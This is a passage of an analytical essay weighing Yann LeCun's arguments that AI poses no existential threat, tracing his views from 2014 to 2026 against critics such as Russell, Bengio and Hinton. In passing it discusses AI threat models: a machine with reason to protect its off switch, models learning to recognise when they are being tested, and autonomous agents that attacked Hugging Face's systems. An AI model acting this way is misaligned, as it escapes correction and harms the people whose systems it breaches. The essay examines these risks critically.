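The reply also doesn't successfully defend LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. He blamed those errors on autoregressive generation, in which a model writes one token after another, and said the cure was to abandon it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download and inspect, still generates text this way, as does DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. Yet Sinha and colleagues found that R1 could carry out more than 100 steps of their adding task, while V3 failed within a handful when it had to answer directly, so the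 improvement did not come from abandoning autoregression.

LeCun could make a broader claim, that no system with token prediction at its core will reach human level, whatever search and training engineers add to it. That would matter a great deal if true, but to make it testable he would have to say in advance what such a system will be unable to do. Using his own examples, he could predict that no robot that plans in words will clear the table in a house it has never seen, or that no such system will learn to drive from 20 hours of practice. If one did, he would have to give up the claim, not just decide that the system was something other than a token predictor.

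A failure would be harder to interpret, because clumsy fingers may also make a robot drop plates. It would help to give a language-model system and one of LeCun's planners the same robot body and the same amount of practice, and see which breaks fewer plates.

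## Whether doubts about language models support the conclusion about safety

LeCun often argues that people have nothing to fear from AI because large language models will never reach human-level intelligence. When the Wall Street Journal asked him whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." and pointed to the limits of LLMs, according to TechSpot. In September 2026, at the Paris university Sciences Po, he responded to Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of the most powerful models. Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports that in his view only AI superior to humans could bring the dangers Amodei describes, and that LLMs are a long way from that.

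LeCun has not set this reasoning out in steps. A complete version would need something like the following:

1. LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence.
2. Only a system at or above that level could threaten humanity's existence.
3. No other kind of AI will reach that level soon.
4. Whichever kind does reach it will be safe.
5. Therefore advanced AI poses no existential threat.

LeCun's doubts about LLMs show only that there is no threat soon, unless he also assumes that the kind of AI that does become superhuman will be safe. If that assumption is right, superhuman AI would be safe whenever it arrived. The limits of LLMs then seem to matter mainly because LeCun considers LLMs an unsafe kind of AI. If LLMs became superhuman, he could no longer say that superhuman AI will be safe.

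### Harm from systems below human level

A machine doesn't have to be as intelligent as people to kill them. LeCun's own 2019 remark that a virus can kill people without being able to predict them counts against the premise that only an equally intelligent machine could threaten them.

Bengio worries about agents that companies are already using. According to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of AI, and he sees autonomous agents as the central threat because they can breach computer systems and manipulate people. He wants guardrails similar to the controls on nuclear arms.

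Weaker systems could do great harm without any plans of their own, because a person who wants to cause a disaster can supply the plan and use AI for the skills they lack. Running many copies of a system can also make up for its low ability. Suppose an attack on a computer network works once in 10,000 attempts. A person who makes ten attempts a day would wait almost three years for a success, on average, but a thousand copies of a program working at the same pace would succeed about once a day. This works only if failed attempts take few resources and the defenders don't learn from them.

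At Sciences Po, LeCun said that widespread cyberattacks and bioterrorism run by a superhuman AI were unrealistic in the short term. At VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, he said email had brought spam and scams and people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He also compared LLMs to the printing press, because he thinks they spread knowledge rather than generate it, and said anyone who blocked them as dangerous would be a "medieval obscurantist". He would rather regulate particular uses of AI, such as medicine and transport, through existing rules than regulate the technology itself.

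People learned to manage spam only because one spam email does little damage and filters can learn from millions of others. They might not get a second chance with an engineered disease. The comparison with printing isn't very reassuring either, because people worry that AI will spread knowledge of how to make pathogens. Unlike books, AI agents can also break into a company's computers. Rules for medicine and transport would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them.

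LeCun's premise is more plausible if we take "existential" strictly. Killing everyone is much harder than killing a million people, and a system that plans badly in the physical world would need a lot of human help to kill everyone. The premise may therefore hold for machines that seize control by themselves, but it is weaker for a disease that people make with a machine's help.

The argument that language models' limits make AI safe is hard to reconcile with LeCun's own greatest fear. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". LeCun doesn't say this could become an existential threat, but a small group that used obedient machines to rule permanently would end most people's control over their future. The machines would need to be good at surveillance and propaganda, not at everything people can do.

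### How much time the doubt buys

LeCun expects machines to surpass people, but through designs other than language models. He told Manyika that "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are still needed. At Sciences Po he said that an intelligence superior to ours would probably emerge, though not in the next three years. In July 2025 he estimated that human-level AI was five to ten years away, which would put it between 2030 and 2035. According to Digital Watch, he expected it to come from designs other than LLMs.

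LeCun is also trying to bring that date closer. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He predicts that the rest of the industry will recognise by early 2027 that it needs to move beyond LLMs, according to Unsupervised Learning's podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026). If he is right, other companies will move money and engineers into his approach, which could shorten the delay he is counting on. But he also told Manyika that a research idea can take five to thirty years to change an industry, as deep learning did.

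A delay helps if people use it well, but some current safety work may not apply to the machines LeCun envisions. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) assumes that future superhuman systems will be largely scaled-up versions of today's models, and counts this as good news because researchers can develop and test safety methods on existing models. If LeCun is right, the systems that matter most will work differently. Engineers who train a chatbot not to blackmail people by email may learn little about how to write a guardrail for a robot that plans in abstract representations.

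### Four cases

LLMs may or may not stall below human level, and LeCun's objective-driven AI may or may not prove safe. Combining these possibilities gives four cases, though LeCun does not divide the question this way.

| | Objective-driven AI proves safe | Objective-driven AI proves unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs stall | His conclusion follows if weaker systems can't be catastrophic and no unsafe third design succeeds | The danger comes later, from his own kind of machine |
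| LLMs reach human level | Safe machines exist, but so do LLMs that he considers unsafe | Both kinds are dangerous |

LeCun's conclusion follows only if LLMs fall short of human-level intelligence and his own design works safely. If LLMs reach that level and his design is safe, the conclusion could still be true, but he would have to show that companies can make LLMs safe after all or that his machines can control them. If his design is unsafe, then even if he is right about LLMs, their limits only postpone the danger.

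Some invented probabilities illustrate how much each part of the argument matters. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that LLMs stall and, independently, an 80 per cent chance that objective-driven AI is safe. The chance of both is 64 per cent. If LeCun proved that LLMs will stall, that chance would rise only to 80 per cent, because the remaining 20 per cent depends entirely on his guardrails.

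LeCun expects machines to surpass people, so he can't rely on the possibility that neither approach will ever reach human level, in which case superhuman machines might never threaten anyone.

A mixture of the two approaches may be more likely. A company could connect a language model to a world model and a search program, and sell the result before anyone knew how to give it reliable guardrails. Such a system could reach human level without the safety LeCun promises for his own design, even if his doubts about pure LLMs are correct.

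### Unsafe but too weak to matter

In the May 2026 podcast LeCun argued that LLMs are "intrinsically unsafe". Less than five months later he told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about agents built on them. The two statements are consistent if LLMs are too weak for their faults to matter much. According to the interpretation in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he agrees with many safety researchers that autoregressive models are uncontrollable, but thinks they aren't powerful enough to be a threat. In Seoul he also said that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity.

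His reassurance about LLMs therefore depends on a forecast of what they will be able to do. LLMs had already surprised him by 2023, as he told TIME, and the mathematical results of 2026 are another reason to be cautious about that forecast. If the forecast is wrong, his view of how LLMs work becomes a reason for alarm. Someone who agrees with him that LLMs are intrinsically unsafe, but sees a one in ten chance that they will reach human level, should expect a one in ten chance of an intrinsically unsafe human-level machine.

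A weak system can still cause serious harm by accident. According to The Korea Times, LeCun said in Seoul that LLMs do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. This is a good reason to doubt that an LLM could plan a takeover, but it is also a reason not to let one run anything important.

LeCun's view of LLMs also weakens his claim that machines are dangerous only if they are designed to be. A reader of *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* thought the claim ignored that engineers might try to align a machine and fail. LLMs seem to be an example, if LeCun is right that they are unsafe, because nobody set out to make them so. He could answer that an unsafe chatbot is far from an existential threat, which is true as long as the chatbot stays weak.

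### A planner with explicit objectives

The machine LeCun wants to build instead of language models is closer to the one Russell fears. It would search for actions that lead to a desired state, as Russell's coffee robot does, although LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, presented it as "steerable and safe". A chatbot may pick up goals in training, but nobody has to give it a target state and a program that searches for ways to reach it. The journalist who covered LeCun's talk for Alliancy concluded that the world models he wants to create seem to be the ones to worry about.

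LeCun also wants his machines to be curious. He told Manyika that a system should be able to estimate how reliable its predictions are, and that when it is uncertain what an action will do, it should take the action and learn from the result. He compared this to infants who drop toys from a highchair to check that they all fall. These estimates would help a machine set its safety margins. But a machine that acts *because* it can't predict the result needs very good rules about where it may experiment, since a machine in charge of a chemical plant could do far more damage than an infant dropping toys.

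*Want to Ensure AI Never Threatens Humanity?*, an essay in LeCun's defence, argues that an AI's goals matter more than its advantage in intelligence over people. It grants that a monkey could not control a human, because humans evolved with goals of their own. But if humans had been created only to help monkeys achieve their goals, the monkeys might have little to fear. This argument supports LeCun's conclusion better than the limits of LLMs do, because it would still apply to machines far more intelligent than people. But it requires engineers to build that purpose correctly, and the essay treats whether they can as the main question.

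LeCun answers Russell that people can inspect and correct objectives when they are explicit. Bengio's worries about current systems give this some support. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of those worries after interviewing Bengio, today's models acquire implicit goals in both major stages of training. Companies then patch bad behaviour as they find it, which gets harder as models learn to recognise when someone is testing them. If engineers could read a machine's objective directly, they would not have to guess it from its behaviour.

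This is an advantage for a rule such as the kitchen robot's minimum distance, but much less of one for a guardrail like empathy. An engineer could find the line that instructs a robot to avoid causing pain and still not know what the robot will classify as pain.

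## How LeCun's public position developed from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 LeCun's main reason for calm was that dangerous machines were a long way off, and he had not yet published a design for safe ones. That May, the year after he joined Facebook, he answered questions on Reddit, including one about Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on "friendly" AI. LeCun replied that people were "still very, very far" from building machines intelligent enough to present an existential risk, so there was time to think about it. But he also called it "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology.

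LeCun was already arguing that AI would progress gradually rather than arrive "one day out of the blue", and he expected it to be no more disruptive than cars, television or indoor plumbing. He also distrusted bold claims about it. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, he advises asking people who say they have solved general intelligence for their error rate on standard image-recognition tests.

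### The dinner with Musk and the 2015 letter

On 19 November 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in Palo Alto, where LeCun and others from Facebook tried unsuccessfully to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, reports LeCun's recollection that Musk told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

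LeCun signed an open letter on AI safety soon afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists him as a signatory, along with Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signatories agreed that AI systems "must do what we want them to do" and that research to achieve this was "both important and timely". The letter mentioned "potential pitfalls" but not extinction, so LeCun could sign it without sharing Musk's fears.

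LeCun was fairly gentle with Musk at the time. He described Musk's remark that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons as "exaggerated, but also misinterpreted", according to Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He also distinguished intelligence from autonomy, since a system can be very intelligent without choosing what to do.

LeCun made his argument about motives in Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, an interview that seems to date from later in 2015. He expected some machines to have emotions, but saw no reason for them to have jealousy or an instinct for self-preservation. He thought machines would have destructive emotions only if people built those emotions in. He suggested building in altruism instead, ten years before he told Hinton that machines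 should have guardrails for empathy.

### Stupid engineers and clever ones

In 2016 LeCun began to base his argument more on the good sense of engineers. In the Facebook post about cars without brakes, he called an AI apocalypse "extremely unlikely" and wrote that any risk of one was at least "another few decades" away. Muehlhauser replied that he and Bostrom had already been saying much the same about the timing, although LeCun had presented his view as a disagreement.

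A few months later LeCun took questions on Quora. According to City A.M.'s *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*, he would not call an existential threat impossible, but thought "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He disagreed with those who claimed that people would have to be very smart to prevent it. He also repeated his idea of building a second AI to destroy a dangerous one, this time apparently in earnest.

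LeCun's forecasts were not always reliable in these years. In January 2016 he said that a machine able to play Go at a high level was unlikely to exist yet. Two weeks later Google's DeepMind revealed AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion some months before. Metz notes that even leading researchers had expected this to take another decade.

In January 2017, LeCun attended a private meeting on AI risk at Asilomar, California, also organised by the Future of Life Institute. That April, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* (Castellanos, 2017) reported that he thought researchers were still decades from matching human intelligence. Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* covered an interview from around this period in which he said robots would not seek world domination, but that society must regulate AI through broad public consensus. The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of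 AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil* made fun of another remark from the interview, that society has "a lot of checks and balances" against evil.

These arguments did not yet answer the objection about instrumental goals. Russell pressed it in his Vanity Fair interview in 2017.

### From motives to architecture

In the 2019 Facebook thread, recorded by Parlons Futur, LeCun insisted to Russell that he understood instrumental convergence. He thought it mattered only in "a fantasy world" where people could design superintelligent machines and still give them "moronic objectives". The essay that started the thread was about motives, but in the comments LeCun turned to safeguards in a machine's objective.

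In the thread, LeCun said he had argued in talks over several years that autonomous machines would need a partly trainable objective. In his 2022 position paper, he made that idea part of a whole design. He had previously relied on the good sense of engineers, saying only which drives people would be foolish to give a machine. Now he could also say which drives they should give it.

LeCun was less consistent about whether it was too early to work on the problem. In 2015 he signed a letter that called research on making AI do what people want "timely" and said that some of it could begin at once. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, he accepted that engineers could hardwire some limits into machines, but he thought such questions were not worth asking yet because nobody had the technology to build autonomous intelligent machines. The two positions are compatible if he had the letter's more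 ordinary topics in mind when he signed, such as computer security. Otherwise, he became less interested in early safety work as AI improved.

### The break with Hinton and Bengio

The three Turing laureates used to disagree less sharply. All three signed the 2015 letter. In the 2019 thread, Bengio took Russell's concerns seriously but told LeCun that both of them were trying to say all this was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media.

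Bengio and Hinton changed their minds more than LeCun did. Bengio had thought superhuman AI was a long way off until he saw ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. LeCun concluded that people were too easily impressed by the same chatbots. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he said that people care so much about language that they mistake fluency for intelligence. They were discussing a new open letter that asked laboratories to stop developing the most powerful models for six months. It came from the same institute as the letter LeCun had signed in 2015.

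The limits of language models became a major part of LeCun's case at this point. In 2014 he could say that dangerous machines were far off without arguing further, since few people disagreed. Once a chatbot could pass a law exam, he had to explain why it was not a big step towards a dangerous machine.

On 13 June 2023, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that AI is a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported the remark alongside a survey from that week in which 42 per cent of 119 chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within ten years. LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. He argued that a superhuman AI would still run in a data centre with an off switch, and that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't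 build it". He opposed rules that would stall research.

LeCun's mention of the off switch in Paris was surprising, because Russell had argued in the 2019 thread that a machine might have a reason to protect it. LeCun gave several replies in that thread, but in Paris he seems to have returned to the point they were meant to defend.

### The Munk Debate

Nine days later, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an American computer scientist, debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto as part of the Munk Debates series. Bengio and Tegmark supported the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat.

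LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. Mitchell thought machines would remain below human level for a long time and called the fears "ungrounded speculation". LeCun expected superhuman machines, but said people would keep them under control because nobody would build one that wasn't safe. He said the danger was about as great as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking asteroids, but nobody has a comparable record for superhuman machines, so his comparison showed how confident he was rather than how large the risk was.

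Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it. An unusually large share, 92 per cent, said they might change their minds. Afterwards, support fell to 61 per cent by one account and 63 per cent by another. Both sides could claim victory, because most of the audience still saw a threat but LeCun and Mitchell had apparently gained votes.

Even the gain is doubtful. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. It is unclear how many did, and those who did may not have been typical of the audience. The moderator also asked for a show of hands, and one viewer who counted the hands visible behind the stage found the two sides nearly equal, though the people sitting there may not have been typical either.

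Support could also fall slightly without either side being more persuasive. If one person in ten on each side switched, 6.7 of every 100 people would leave the larger side and 3.3 would join it, so its support would drop from 67 to 63.6 per cent. A fall to 61 per cent would need about 18 per cent of each side to switch, which is a lot but not absurd in an audience so willing to reconsider.

The vote would be hard to interpret even if the count were perfect. Someone who voted against the motion may have agreed with Mitchell that superhuman machines are too far off to worry about, a view LeCun doesn't share. An audience's opinion after a debate is also weak evidence about what such machines would do.

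### Repeating the old arguments

By January 2024, LeCun had more reasons for dismissing the existential threat, but he still gave the oldest ones first. When TIME asked why he called the threat "preposterous", he began with the "fallacy" that an intelligent system must want control. He added that building a wish to dominate into a machine would be useless as well as stupid, because "nobody would buy it anyway". He is probably right that few people want a domineering chatbot, but customers do pay for persistent agents, and their persistence was enough to cause trouble at Hugging Face.

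He did not mention in that answer his 2019 concession to Russell that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives. A magazine interview leaves little room for qualifications, and he went on to describe the "long, arduous process" of building safety guardrails. Still, a reader who knew only the interview might think his critics were mainly worried about machines with a lust for power.

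### Leaving Meta

LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025. He had said for years that the industry should move beyond language models, and the investors who have put more than $1 billion into AMI Labs would benefit if he was right.

His attacks on people who warn about AI became more personal. In an October 2026 interview with Fortune, he called Dario Amodei "crazy". He also said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which, Constantin reported, he meant effective altruism. The previous month, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, had drawn wide attention to AI risk by writing that staff at the laboratories believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

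LeCun did not change his conclusion that autumn. In November, twelve years after the dinner in Palo Alto, he was still arguing with Musk, now over whether superintelligence had arrived.

### His changing timelines

LeCun has rarely given exact dates for human-level AI, and his remarks do not all refer to the same milestone. Together they suggest that he now expects human-level AI sooner than he once did.

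| Date | What he said | Where |
|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | "Very, very far" from machines that could present an existential risk | Reddit |
| 2015 | No idea when human-level AI will come; an AI like the one in the film *Her* is decades away | Business Insider |
| February 2016 | No risk of an AI apocalypse for "another few decades" | Facebook post |
| April 2017 | Decades away from matching human intelligence | Castellanos |
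| June 2023 | Machines will outsmart people, but not for many years | Taylor |
| January 2024 | "Still very far" even from the level of a cat | TIME |
| December 2024 | "Probably over the next decade or two" | UN Security Council |
| July 2025 | Human-level AI possible within five to ten years | Digital Watch |
| September 2026 | Superior intelligence likely to emerge, but not within three years | Sciences Po |

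If "decades" meant at least two, in 2017 LeCun expected human-level machines no earlier than about 2037. His 2025 estimate points to between 2030 and 2035. His predicted date has therefore moved earlier, though perhaps not by much, because the 2025 figure was optimistic and the December 2024 remark is ambiguous. His remark at Sciences Po gives only a lower limit, but it fits the 2025 estimate.

LeCun has always expected advanced AI to turn out well, but he became more confident that there was nothing to fear as its estimated date came closer. In 2014 he thought the existential threat was a serious but distant problem. In 2016 he would not rule it out. By 2023 he was calling the idea ridiculous, and by 2026 he was not worried at all.

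A charitable explanation for this is that in 2014 he was relying on advanced AI being far off, and he now relies on a design, so a shorter timeline needn't worry him if the design works. But most tests of his guardrails have involved tasks such as parking simulated cars, which is a modest basis for so much extra confidence. Years of public argument may also have hardened his views, as they often do.

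LeCun gave more reasons for his position over time, as anyone defending a view for twelve years should. He added safeguards to his argument when Russell raised instrumental goals, and he gave more attention to the limits of language models when chatbots made people think human-level AI was close. But he put less emphasis on the comparison with nuclear technology and biotechnology, and in later years he preferred to talk about cars and jets, whose accidents usually stay local.

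### Whose interests the arguments serve

Some critics have wondered whether LeCun believed his optimism or expressed it because he worked for Meta, which stood to lose from strict limits on releasing models openly. His job may well have affected what he noticed and whom he trusted. But he was making his argument about AI's motives by 2015, about eight years before Meta released its first Llama model, and he has kept making it since he left the company.

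His departure isn't a perfect test, because he still has a stake in the dispute. AMI Labs will find it easier to attract money and customers if people believe that language models are a dead end and that objective-driven machines are safe. His experience may matter as much as his finances, because it gives him an understandable reason to trust engineers. In a 2026 conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said that automatic emergency braking, which uses the convolutional networks he helped develop, had cut frontal collisions in Europe by 40 per cent, and that he was proud of it.

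LeCun accuses the other side of serving its own interests too, through regulatory capture. The charge is plausible, since established firms in many industries have supported regulation that was hardest on newcomers. In the Fortune interview he also pointed to personal connections. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. LeCun said that Dario Amodei tries to keep his distance from effective altruism but is "totally into it". Constantin notes that Amodei denies being an adherent, and that Anthropic says its staff hold a range of views.

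The charge doesn't fit some of the most prominent people who warn about AI. Hinton gave up his job at Google to do so, which suggests he wasn't trying to help Google keep out competitors. Bengio is a university professor. Musk's case is more complicated, because in 2015 he both gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million and helped found OpenAI.

Both accusations could be true, and whether AI is dangerous would still need to be examined. Amodei might want rules that hurt his rivals and also be right about the danger, or LeCun might want freedom for his own products and also be right that the danger is imaginary.

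A speaker's interests matter more when a claim depends on trust. Anyone can check the coffee robot's arithmetic or the formula for a chatbot's errors without knowing who pays the person who wrote it. But when LeCun said in 2023 that people would not build a machine they knew to be unsafe, he was predicting how companies like his employer would behave under pressure to make money. Listeners had good reason to ask for more than his word, just as they would if Anthropic or OpenAI proposed safety rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow.
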